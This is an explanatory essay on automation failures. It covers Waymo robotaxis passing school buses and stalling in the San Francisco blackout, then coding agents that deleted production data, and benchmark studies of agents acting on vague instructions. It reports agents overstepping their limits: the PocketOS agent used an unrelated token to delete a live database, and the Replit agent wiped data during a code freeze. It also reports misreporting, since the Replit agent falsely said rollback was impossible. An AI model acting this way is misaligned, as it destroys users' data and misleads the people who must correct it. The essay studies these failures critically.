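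Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* lists milder measures that Waymo could have taken, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid buses. Waymo's refusal to take its cars off the streets twice a day is defensible if they injure fewer people than human drivers do, since riders would otherwise go back to more dangerous cars. But that argument depends on the software update having worked, and the evidence for that was already doubtful. The district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had changed the software. Some of those may have involved cars still waiting for the update, which was not complete until 17 November, but that can't explain the violations in January.

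### The assistant who answered "No"

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The sequence that followed comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). (The NTSB, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and makes recommendations but has no power to regulate.)

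Three other cars overtook the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then set off and passed the bus, whose arms were still out. The car behind did the same, and neither car crashed.

The software had already made the right decision, and the human assistant reversed it. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not cover what the assistant could see or how long they looked. The bus may have looked inactive because four cars drove past it, though this is speculation.

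As in the Cruise crash, waiting unnecessarily does far less harm than moving by mistake. A safer design would let one person's answer keep a car stopped but require a second opinion before the car moved against evidence from its own cameras. Cars would then sometimes wait behind a parked bus with a broken stop arm, and staff would have more questions to answer.

Two days later a Waymo car passed another Austin bus, this one on a special-needs route. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering nearly 3,000 vehicles to find out whether the update had failed. Most of the violations had come after the update, according to Claims Journal. Koopman counts two failed fixes and points out that so many reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. In Atlanta, a violation is discovered only if somebody sees it.

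Both federal agencies are also investigating a crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old crossing the street near an elementary school. According to the NTSB, the crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of the 15 mph stretch.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, three weeks before the Austin assistant gave a wrong answer, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights along major roads. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, the same rule that human drivers follow, but a car sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the requests came in a "concentrated spike". Staff could not answer them fast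 enough, and some cars added to the jams while they waited. Waymo eventually suspended the service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Here the software detected the condition and had a correct rule for it, but the confirmation step failed. Waymo had added that step "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller, and it had worked in smaller outages.

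Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, objects that the cars appeared to stop in junctions and traffic lanes while they waited. A system that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't count as "Level 4", the industry's grade for a car that can bring itself to safety without a human's help. Smith would like the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard, so that not every halt qualifies. Where a car stops also determines how much harm a slow staff response does, because a car in a junction obstructs traffic for as long as it waits, while one at the kerb can wait a long time without harm.

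Smith and the law scholar Matt Wansley had also called for emergency plans that allow for "overwhelmed remote assistants", so the failure was foreseeable. Before Waymo explained what had happened, Smith speculated that the phone networks might have been down, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the company might have been bad at deciding which requests to answer first. The order of answers could matter even if the problem was the backlog Waymo describes, because robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and a car that gets its answer before the one blocking it still can't move.

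### A queue with invented numbers

A simple model with invented numbers shows why the trouble came on so abruptly. If the staff can answer 60 requests a minute and the cars send 20 a minute on a normal day, the staff are busy a third of the time and answer almost at once. In a blackout the cars send 100 a minute, so the queue grows by 40 requests every minute, and each new request has to wait until the staff have answered everything ahead of it.

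| Time since the blackout began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 400 | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| 30 minutes | 1,200 | 20 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 2,400 | 40 minutes |

If the power returns after an hour and demand drops back to 20 requests a minute, the staff can handle the new requests and clear 40 old ones a minute, so they need another hour to catch up.

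The table overstates how much the queue grows. A real queue levels off because a car that is stuck waiting sends no further requests. Suppose the 100 requests a minute come from 1,000 cars, each of which needs an answer once every 10 minutes of driving. The queue grows until 400 cars are waiting. The other 600 then send 60 requests a minute, which the staff can just handle, so the queue stops growing. At that point two-fifths of the fleet is stopped in the road, and each of those cars waits 6 minutes 40 seconds for its answer.

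An outage half as large would produce about 50 requests a minute and hardly any queue, which fits Waymo's remark about smaller outages. Handling those revealed little about how the system would handle the larger one. The model also shows why planning from averages is a mistake. If cars ran into trouble independently, their requests would be spread across the day and a modest reserve of staff would be enough, but a blackout makes them all send requests about the same problem at the same time.

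The company could hire enough people to answer 100 requests a minute, but on normal days they would be idle 80% of the time. It could instead make the cars ask for help less often. Halving the requests in this hypothetical example would reduce demand to 50 a minute, and no queue would form. Waymo chose the second option, with updates that give the cars information about regional outages so that they cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". Whether this makes the cars less safe depends on how often a human's answer used to prevent a mistake, and Waymo's account includes no figure for that.

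### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but they leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest.

Automation also makes that part harder. Operators who rarely control a process by hand lose the skill, and in an emergency they have little time to work out what the process has been doing. Bainbridge also cited wartime and post-war research which found that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Better automation gives its supervisors less practice, so she concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

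The assistant in the Austin case had only the leftover task. The software handled the ordinary street and passed the one question it could not settle to a person more than a thousand miles away who had not been following the scene. A driver in the car would have watched the bus pull up. The exchange also illustrates another of Bainbridge's ironies, that people must check the decisions of a machine installed because it does the job better than they do. The car had a full set of sensors at the scene, yet it deferred to the remote assistant.

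Waymo's assistants have a different job from Bainbridge's operators, who had to notice trouble themselves and then take over the controls. The assistants respond when a car contacts them, and the car keeps driving itself, so long hours of watching an uneventful screen are not the obvious explanation for the "No". The greater danger may be that assistants start to answer by habit if nearly every question has a harmless answer, much as software users with approval fatigue click through an agent's permission requests.

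The blackout showed a problem that her paper treats less directly. She wrote mostly about operators responsible for one plant, whereas a remote team serves a whole fleet. To be economical, a robotaxi service needs each assistant to cover many cars, which works only while few cars need help at once. Training would not have prevented the backlog in San Francisco, because even a team of perfect assistants who could answer 60 requests a minute would fall behind if 100 a minute came in.

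### What injury rates can show

Waymo usually responds to criticism by citing its injury record, which is strong. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, draws Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA. It compares Waymo's crash rate per mile with that of human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in similar vehicles.

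The researchers found that Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of 11 types of crash. Collisions with other vehicles at junctions that led to a reported injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%), and crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent. The researchers work for Waymo and the company supplied the mileage, but the crash reports are public, and a modest error in the human benchmark would not reverse differences this large. Rivers reports that Waymo more recently claimed 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

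Such an average is the right kind of evidence for deciding whether a city is better off with these cars than without them, but it is much less useful for finding gaps like those in the recalls. In a hypothetical case, human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, 5 of them beside stopped school buses. Robotaxis have 250 over the same distance, 50 of them beside stopped school buses. The robotaxis' total is 75% lower, even though they have ten times as many injury crashes beside school buses, where they endanger children getting off.

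Waymo knew of no collisions from the school bus fault it recalled in December 2025, and it reported none from the closed freeway lanes, so a count of injury crashes would not have revealed either defect. Traffic violations give an earlier warning, as near misses do in aviation, but nobody knows how many illegal passes happen on average before a car hits a child.

The average also reflects particular software on particular roads. The study's data end in January 2025, more than six months before the release that caused cars to drive past school buses and well before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public. Koopman argued that if the school-bus failures were new, the earlier safe miles had been driven by different software and did not predict how the new software would behave. The December 2025 recall filing supports the premise that the failures were new, at least for the fault it describes,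 which it attributes to the August release. But most of the software presumably carries over from one release to the next, so most of the evidence still applies. Koopman's argument is stronger for rare situations, where a release can perform badly without noticeably changing the overall results. Deaths are rarer still, so showing that a fleet causes fewer of them takes far more driving.

It is unclear whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that they commit perhaps ten times as many violations, while Waymo maintained after its update that they were better than human drivers. Human drivers also do badly, and on 12 January five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were driven by people. Settling the question would require counting how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus and how often each passes it. Austin's bus cameras could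 supply much of that count.

A reader of Koopman's post asked whether it matters that the cars are worse in a few rare cases if they still save many lives overall. As with Cruise, the lives saved are a reason to keep the cars on the road, but they don't justify leaving the rare failures unfixed. Waymo could have kept nearly all of the benefit while staying away from Austin's schools for a few hours a day. The remaining risk also falls on children outside the cars, while passengers gain the most from the service.

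## A coding agent that deleted a company's database: PocketOS, 2026

Robotaxi companies have to report their crashes to regulators, but when a coding agent does damage, the public usually finds out only because the person affected writes about it. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to run their reservations, payments and fleets. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent took 9 seconds to delete the company's live database and the backups attached to it.

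Two people with direct knowledge of the deletion have published accounts of it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day, when the data still seemed lost. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gives the version of Railway, the company that hosted the database. Both men had a stake, since Crane blamed two suppliers and had contacted lawyers, and Abdelwahab's post also promotes Railway's own tools for agents. Their accounts agree on the main facts, and both include the command that deleted the database. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor, which makes the agent, or from Anthropic, which makes the language model behind it.

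### The sequence of events

PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model on sale. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before they reach the live version, called production. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a login detail did not match what the system expected.

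The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a customer's data, whereas a careful programmer would have reported the problem. It needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the company instructions. Railway immediately deleted the volume, which was the one PocketOS used in production.

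Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Recent subscribers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

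### How much PocketOS lost

Published accounts disagree on the date and on the size of the loss. Crane says the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement on 23 April. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, also gives 24 April. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) shows 27 April, but this is the date of OECD's catalogue entry, not the deletion.

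According to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*, Cooper restored the data on Sunday evening, within an hour, from "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site. Crane's message confirming the recovery is dated Monday, 27 April, but the difference may be due to time zones.

The same article reports that three months of records were still missing, and the OECD entry lists "significant data loss". But Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete. Full recovery is more likely. The three-month gap matches the old copy PocketOS was using on Saturday, before Railway restored its own copy, so the later reports probably repeated Crane's first post. Crane also thanked God and praised Railway's service, though he would have had every reason to complain if records were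 still missing. PocketOS and its customers therefore seem to have had about two days of disruption and a lot of manual work, but no permanent loss of the database.

### Which safeguards would have made a difference

Several things had to go wrong together. The table considers each condition separately and assumes that everything else stayed the same.

| Condition | Alternative | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
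| The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume | It reports the mismatch and waits | No deletion |
| A token lay in a file the agent could read | PocketOS keeps its tokens out of reach | No deletion by this route |
| The token could delete volumes | The token can only change domain settings | No deletion |
| The API asked for no confirmation | It asks for one | Depends on who has to confirm |
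| The API deleted at once | It waits 48 hours | A short outage |
| The usable backups disappeared with the volume | PocketOS keeps a nightly copy elsewhere | A longer outage, with up to a day's records lost |

PocketOS and Cursor had tried to control the agent's choices with written rules. One rule, which the agent later quoted, banned "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover a disk at a hosting company, though any programmer would have seen that the same caution applied. Adding disks to the rule would have closed this specification gap but left others open. Another rule, which included an expletive for emphasis, prohibited guessing. It did apply to this situation, but it did not prevent the deletion.

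Crane says that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything, and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says that tokens could be limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway's setup process steered people towards the broadest kind. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Abdelwahab's limits mostly concern where a token works, while Crane wanted limits on what it can do. A company mostly needs custom domains for its live services, so a token for managing them would probably have needed access to production even if PocketOS had chosen the narrowest scope. That access would also have allowed it to delete the production volume. Railway did offer finer permissions, but through a separate login system that it had designed for third-party apps.

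An agent can type "DELETE" as easily as a person can, so Crane asks for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete on its own, such as a text message to the owner. Even a plain warning might have helped. The agent later wrote that it had mistaken the volume for a staging one. If so, a message that the volume held production data would have contradicted the mistake before the deletion.

The case for a delay is the clearest. Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their services, already held deleted volumes for 48 hours in case someone changed their mind, but the API did not. Railway's engineers had apparently planned for people who click the wrong button, but assumed that anyone who wrote a program to delete a volume meant it to do so. With the same delay in the API, Crane could have reversed the deletion within minutes of noticing it, whatever had led the agent to send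 the command. Railway added the delay that week.

Railway had given some thought to agents. Cooper's first reply to Crane added, "We have evals for this", meaning tests of how an AI system behaves. He may have been referring to Railway's own agent, which the company tests continuously and which shows deletions to the user for review. Those tests could not have covered the agent at PocketOS, which was another company's product and sent its command straight to the API. In Latent Space's *Railway*, a podcast interview recorded before 19 May 2026, Cooper predicted that an agent working on live servers without safe ways to copy data would eventually destroy a production database.

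Backups would have limited the damage without preventing the deletion. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups, a detail Crane calls "buried". The off-site copies that saved PocketOS existed throughout, but Crane did not know about them, and for more than a day nobody at Railway told him the data could be restored. Most of the harm in this case came from the delay in finding a good backup.

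### Whether PocketOS was to blame

The technology writer John Gruber (2026) had little sympathy, comparing the use of coding agents near live systems to driving a race car on public roads. He said to keep the agent "sandboxed away from your production database". Crane, posting as jeremyccrane, answered similar critics on the forum Hacker News in *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*. He wrote that the company had followed all of Cursor's rules, thought its keys were protected, and trusted a heavily used provider's backups.

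Gruber's advice is sound, but Crane believed he was following it. The agent was working in staging, and PocketOS did not know that a token for web domains also gave access to production. The two environments had different names, but the permissions did not keep them separate. To keep an agent away from a live database, a company has to know what every password and token within the agent's reach can do, and small companies often don't know this.

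The critics have a stronger case about the backups. Several pointed out that Crane's post contained no self-criticism, and one cited the "3-2-1" rule, which calls for three copies of anything important, on two kinds of storage, with one copy kept somewhere else. The only usable backup PocketOS had of its own was three months old. A failed disk or a resentful employee could also have exposed that weakness.

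### Why the agent's "confession" proves little

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent went through its rules, listed what it had failed to check and concluded, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this as the agent admitting its failures "on the record".

A language model writes such a reply the same way it writes other text, by continuing the conversation so far. That conversation presumably contained the rules, the command, the news that the data was gone and a question from the owner, so an apology that matches the rules to the actions was an obvious continuation. As one commenter in the Hacker News thread argued, another model or a person could read the same log and write an equally good explanation without knowing what had happened inside the model when it sent the command.

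Most of the "confession" lists things the agent failed to do, such as reading Railway's documentation and checking whether staging and production shared the volume. A log of the session would also show these omissions. The only cause it gives is that the agent guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. This explanation may be right, but the outcome would have been the same if the agent had copied the wrong volume's identifier, or if the difference between staging and production had played no part in how the model chose the command.

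Some commenters objected that models have limited access to their own processing, and cited Anthropic's research on introspection. Another quoted that research as finding that models fail to demonstrate it "most of the time". Occasional introspection is of little use for explaining a single event, because the user can't tell whether it worked that time. Others noted that people invent reasons too, citing Roger Sperry's experiments with patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. That is a fair point about people, but it gives little reason to trust the agent. Accident investigators don't rely on a driver's account alone either, and also look for physical evidence such as skid marks.

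Crane confirms that the rules the agent quoted in its reply match Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own. Since the agent could quote them after the deletion, they had probably not dropped out of its working record, as instructions sometimes do on long tasks.

The full session log would be better evidence, including any reasoning the model wrote before it acted, although that reasoning may also leave out what influenced the result. Repeating the task would be better still. Engineers could rebuild the staging environment and have the agent attempt the same job 100 times, then clearly label the volume as production and run the job another 100 times. If deletions became much rarer with the label, the agent's explanation would have some support.

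### Replit and the Swedish television season

An earlier deletion shows how an agent's account of events can mislead its user. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing an agent from the coding platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", a ban on any change to the live system.

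In this case the stated limit plainly covered the deletion, so a badly worded rule doesn't explain the failure. The freeze was an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to change the database. Vanlightly recounts that the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback (returning the database to an earlier saved state) was impossible and the data was permanently lost. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. He could check the agent's claim this way, whereas the reasons in the PocketOS "confession" could not be checked. If he had believed the claim, he might have lost data that the platform could still restore.

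Software that enforces a limit can also have faults. Crane describes a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in how Cursor enforced Plan Mode, which is advertised as limiting an agent to reading files until the user approves a plan.

In another widely reported case, it isn't clear that an agent deleted anything. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet quoted unnamed sources on the loss of a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show for the broadcaster TV4, a month before its premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarizes the claim that the production company had let an AI agent into the server that held the edited episodes, and that the agent had erased the whole project. TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown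 but said it knew nothing about AI involvement. After an investigation it blamed "the human factor" (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*), and it denied that an agent was responsible (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

"The human factor" could include a person who gave an agent too much access, but TV4's denial goes further than that. The broadcaster has a reputation to protect and the sources are anonymous, so the agent's part in the loss remains unconfirmed. Nobody has described what instructions the agent had, if there was one, so we can't tell which limit it broke or which one its users forgot to mention. The backup failed, but the raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again. They will have to repeat months of work, whereas Lemkin only needed to restore an earlier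 version. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) puts the new premiere in 2027.

### What reports of deletions cannot show

Such stories now appear regularly. Days after the Replit deletion, Vanlightly came across a user who had lost files to Google's Gemini command-line agent while trying it out. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. These reports don't show that agents do this often, or more often than they used to, because they don't include the number of tasks that agents finished without deleting anything. A growing number of stories may only mean that more people use agents.

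The number of news reports is not enough to estimate how often coding agents delete data, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 deletions make the news in a year. If victims publicise half of all cases and agents carry out a billion tasks, there were 40 deletions, or one in 25 million tasks. If victims publicise one case in 1,000 and agents carry out 10 million tasks, there were 20,000 deletions, or one in 500 tasks. Both rates are consistent with the same 20 reports, yet they differ by a factor of 50,000. By contrast, Waymo and its critics can debate a rate of crashes per mile.

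The cases that become public are also unusual. Crane and Lemkin both had an audience and a dramatic story, unlike a programmer who restores a folder from last night's backup. Accounts can also misplace blame, since an employee who deleted the wrong folder can say the agent did it, and a company embarrassed by its agent can call the loss human error.

More articles about an incident do not necessarily provide more evidence. Much of the coverage of PocketOS derives from Crane's first post, which he wrote before he knew the data was recoverable. The OECD's catalogue entry, whose summary is AI-generated, still records a significant loss of data and lists real estate among the affected industries, although PocketOS mainly serves car-rental firms. Anyone who compiled statistics from the catalogue would repeat both errors.

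A single report can still prove that a sequence of events is possible, and that may be enough to act on. Railway did not need a failure rate to see that its API lacked a protection its dashboard had. Crane also says the suppliers' failures made the outcome "inevitable", but one deletion can't establish that. He stresses that PocketOS was using the most capable model available, to answer in advance the objection that it should have bought a better one. His experience shows that the best model on sale was not a sufficient safeguard, but not whether weaker models delete databases more often. Researchers can learn that only by giving different agents the same tasks and counting how often they take actions they weren't authorized to take.

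## Tests of agents given incomplete instructions

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a set of tasks that each have a known right action but incomplete instructions. This design lets researchers count how often an agent oversteps, meaning that it acts on the wrong object or does something broader or more destructive than the task required. The 69 tasks are routine jobs in software operations, such as deleting an old branch of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each one simplifies a real operation and is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's manual.

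Each job has one environment and one safe action, which stay the same while the instruction changes. The researchers wrote a complete instruction for each job by hand, then swapped phrases in it to produce 31 others. The wordings differ in how clearly they state the intended action (four levels), how precisely they identify the object (four levels), and their blast radius, meaning how much the action can damage and whether anyone can undo it (two levels). That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per job and 2,208 in all. Since only the wording differs within a job, any consistent change in an agent's behaviour must come from the wording.

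### One job in five wordings

One of the jobs is to delete a temporary branch, a side copy of the code that a programmer made to try something out. In the example here, the repository (the project's store of code) also holds a colleague's test branch and the branch for the next release. The wordings below are invented, but they vary in the same ways as the real ones.

| What changes | Instruction |
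|---|---|
| Nothing | "Delete the branch temp/login-test from our practice repository." |
| Target | "Delete the old test branch from our practice repository." |
| Intent | "The branch temp/login-test in our practice repository needs sorting out." |
| Blast radius | "Delete the branch temp/login-test from the repository every team releases from." |
| All three | "The old test branch in the repository every team releases from needs sorting out." |

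When the agent stops, a program compares the environment with its earlier state. If the agent deleted temp/login-test and did nothing else, the run is a safe success. If it deleted the colleague's branch, the run counts as a wrong target. If it used a broader or more destructive operation than necessary, such as forcing the deletion of a branch when an ordinary command would do, the run counts as overscope. A command that deletes every branch whose name begins with "temp" counts as both overscope and a wrong target because it also deletes the colleague's branch, but a test that checked only whether temp/login-test was gone would pass that run.

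If the agent changes nothing, a language model labels the agent's last message as a question, a refusal or a plan. A person who checked 100 of these labels agreed with 85 and found seven cases unclear.

### Guessing at a vague target

Ji and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. A harness is the software that runs a model's commands and returns the results. All three models ran in OpenCode, an open harness, and the first two also ran in their makers' harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. The agents worked without human confirmation.

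Among runs in which an agent acted, 67.9% succeeded safely when the instruction named the exact object, compared with 8.6% when the description was vaguest.

| Share of all runs | Exact target | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 48.1% | 5.1% |
| Overstep | 22.8% | 54.4% |
| No action | 29.1% | 40.5% |

Much of the fall in safe successes comes from the test's design. The vaguest wordings fit several objects but only one counts as right, so an agent that acts has to guess, however capable it is. The rate at which agents acted anyway is more telling. It fell only modestly, from 70.9% of runs with an exact target to 59.5%. A new employee who was told to delete "the old branch" and found three would usually ask which one.

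The two kinds of overstep often occur together. When targets were vaguest, 75.1% of the runs in which the agent acted involved a wrong target and 87.0% were overscope. The published rates imply that about 71% were both. As targets became vaguer, overscope without a wrong target fell from about 23% of these runs to 16%. Vague targets therefore led agents to the wrong objects, and overscope rose along with those errors.

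Vagueness about the intended action did less harm. As the wording of the action went from clearest to vaguest, safe successes fell from 50.9% to 29.4% of the runs in which the agent acted. For example, an agent that reads that the branch temp/login-test "needs sorting out" isn't told what to do, but it still has the branch's name.

### Counting oversteps over all runs

The study's headline finding is that agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Across all runs, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%.

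| Model and harness | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Oversteps as a share of runs with an action | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
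| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

Which system looks worst depends on whether the rate covers all runs or only those in which the system acted. DeepSeek-v4 overstepped most often across all runs because it nearly always acted, but it tied for the lowest rate among runs in which it acted. It also had the most safe successes. The figures for all runs are better for estimating how often a request will end in damage.

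Neither range predicts how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The averages give all 32 wordings equal weight, though only two are fully clear about both the action and the object, and nobody knows how often real users write such vague instructions. Each job also has a single correct action, so an agent that took a defensible alternative, such as archiving the branch, might get no credit. Ji and colleagues describe their rates as a "lower-bound stress test", but the rates seem closer to an upper bound, because real workplaces add human confirmation and background knowledge, which should both reduce oversteps. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are also small, cheap models, well behind the best that developers now sell.

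### Why a larger blast radius changed so little

Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained operation and in 64.0% when it described a shared or live system. The largest drop for any combination of model and harness was five percentage points. Refusals rose from 0.5% of runs to 1.0%.

Some of this indifference is reasonable. If a user names the exact branch and says that it is in the live repository, deleting it is what the user asked for. The danger was also described only in the instructions. The environment stayed the same, so an agent that inspected it would have found no added signs of danger. But the averages also include vague instructions, where the agent has to guess, and a guess that is tolerable in a practice repository may not be in a live one.

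Ji and colleagues suggest that agents ask more readily when they can identify a specific missing detail. When the target is missing, the agent can list the candidates and ask which one the user meant. A warning that the system is live signals danger but doesn't give the agent a missing detail to ask about. The rates at which agents asked questions fit this explanation. Agents asked more often at each step as the target grew vaguer. As the intent grew vaguer, Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30.2%, 33.9% and 63.1% of runs, but the rate fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level, where there may have been nothing definite left to ask about. For a larger blast radius, its rate rose only from 42.0% to 47.1%.

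The explanation is plausible, though the study did not test it directly. It does not excuse the agents, because they could still have asked for confirmation rather than a missing fact, for example, "This will affect every team. Shall I go ahead?" The researchers argue that training that rewards completed tasks favours action over restraint, which may be why agents seldom ask such questions.

The part of the system an agent worked on affected overscope far more than any warning in the instruction did. Overscope occurred in 14.4% of runs on jobs such as closing issues, and in no more than 37.6% of runs in any of the seven areas where a job changes a single bounded object. It reached 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. In those two areas, agents work through settings that many services share, so an agent trying to silence one alert may edit a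 rule that controls all of them.

The size of that gap is uncertain. Agents used real Git but simulated versions of the heavier tools common in those two areas, so some of the difference could come from the simulation. The smallest sufficient change is also harder to define for a shared setting than for a branch. In addition, the paper's task list has seven infrastructure jobs, while its discussion of limitations gives three. The direction of the result is still believable, and it is worrying because mistakes spread furthest in these systems.

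### How the harness affects questions

How often a model asks questions can depend on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after presenting a plan. The researchers conjecture that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit tool for it. The model also matters, since Haiku 4.5 asked often in both of its harnesses and DeepSeek-v4 hardly ever asked.

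They advise users to choose a harness with such a tool, but their figures only weakly support this advice. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, yet it overstepped about as often (32.6% against 32.2%) and had fewer safe successes (15.5% against 25.3%). Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on both measures in the harness where it asked more. Two comparisons can't show whether the advice is sound, and the harnesses differ in other ways, but an agent that asks more questions may not be asking them where they are needed.

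*Ambig-SWE*, a study of coding agents given vague instructions, separates three abilities needed for a useful question: noticing that information is missing, asking for it specifically, and using the answer. UnderSpecBench measures how often agents ask, but its safety scores give no credit for a good question, and its runs don't show what an agent would have done with the reply.

### Searching for harm from ordinary requests

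Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, tested stronger models as computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. They built a system called AutoElicit to search for harmless-looking instructions that lead to harm, rather than fixing the wordings in advance.

The search starts from an ordinary task in OSWorld, a collection of realistic desktop jobs. A language model proposes a plausible accident and rewords the instruction slightly to make it more likely. Other models reject any rewording that is unrealistic or explicitly asks for the harm. The agent then carries out the task. If nothing goes wrong, the system analyses the attempt and tries a new wording, for up to ten rounds. The researchers prepared 361 starting points for this search from 66 tasks.

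In one case, the task was to set up a restricted account for remote login. The agent switched on password login for the whole machine, which weakened the security of every account on it.

Jones and colleagues found harmful wordings for 72.5% of starting points with Claude Haiku 4.5 on tasks in the operating system, and for 60.8% on tasks that spanned several applications. With Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, the rates were 85.0% and 86.7%. These higher rates do not show that Opus was more dangerous, because the researchers filtered only the Haiku starting points, leaving out any task that had caused harm in five runs with its original wording. The 120 starting points for Opus were a random sample.

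The automatic judge also overreported harm. In a follow-up on the starting points that had produced the worst results with Haiku, it reported harm from Opus 4.5 in 93.3% of operating-system cases, but human reviewers confirmed harm in only 56.7%. For tasks across several applications, the judge reported harm in 90.0% of cases and reviewers confirmed it in 80.0%. For Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using, the judge reported harm in 80% of operating-system cases and 70% of multi-application cases, but these results had only preliminary human screening. Even allowing for many false positives, strong models clearly had the same weakness.

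These percentages measure how often a determined search finds a wording that causes harm, not the risk of a single request. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of causing harm, at least one of ten attempts would do so about 72% of the time. The attempts were not independent, because each new wording built on earlier unsuccessful ones, and 69% to 86% of the successes needed at least one such revision. The risk from an ordinary request could therefore be far below 12%.

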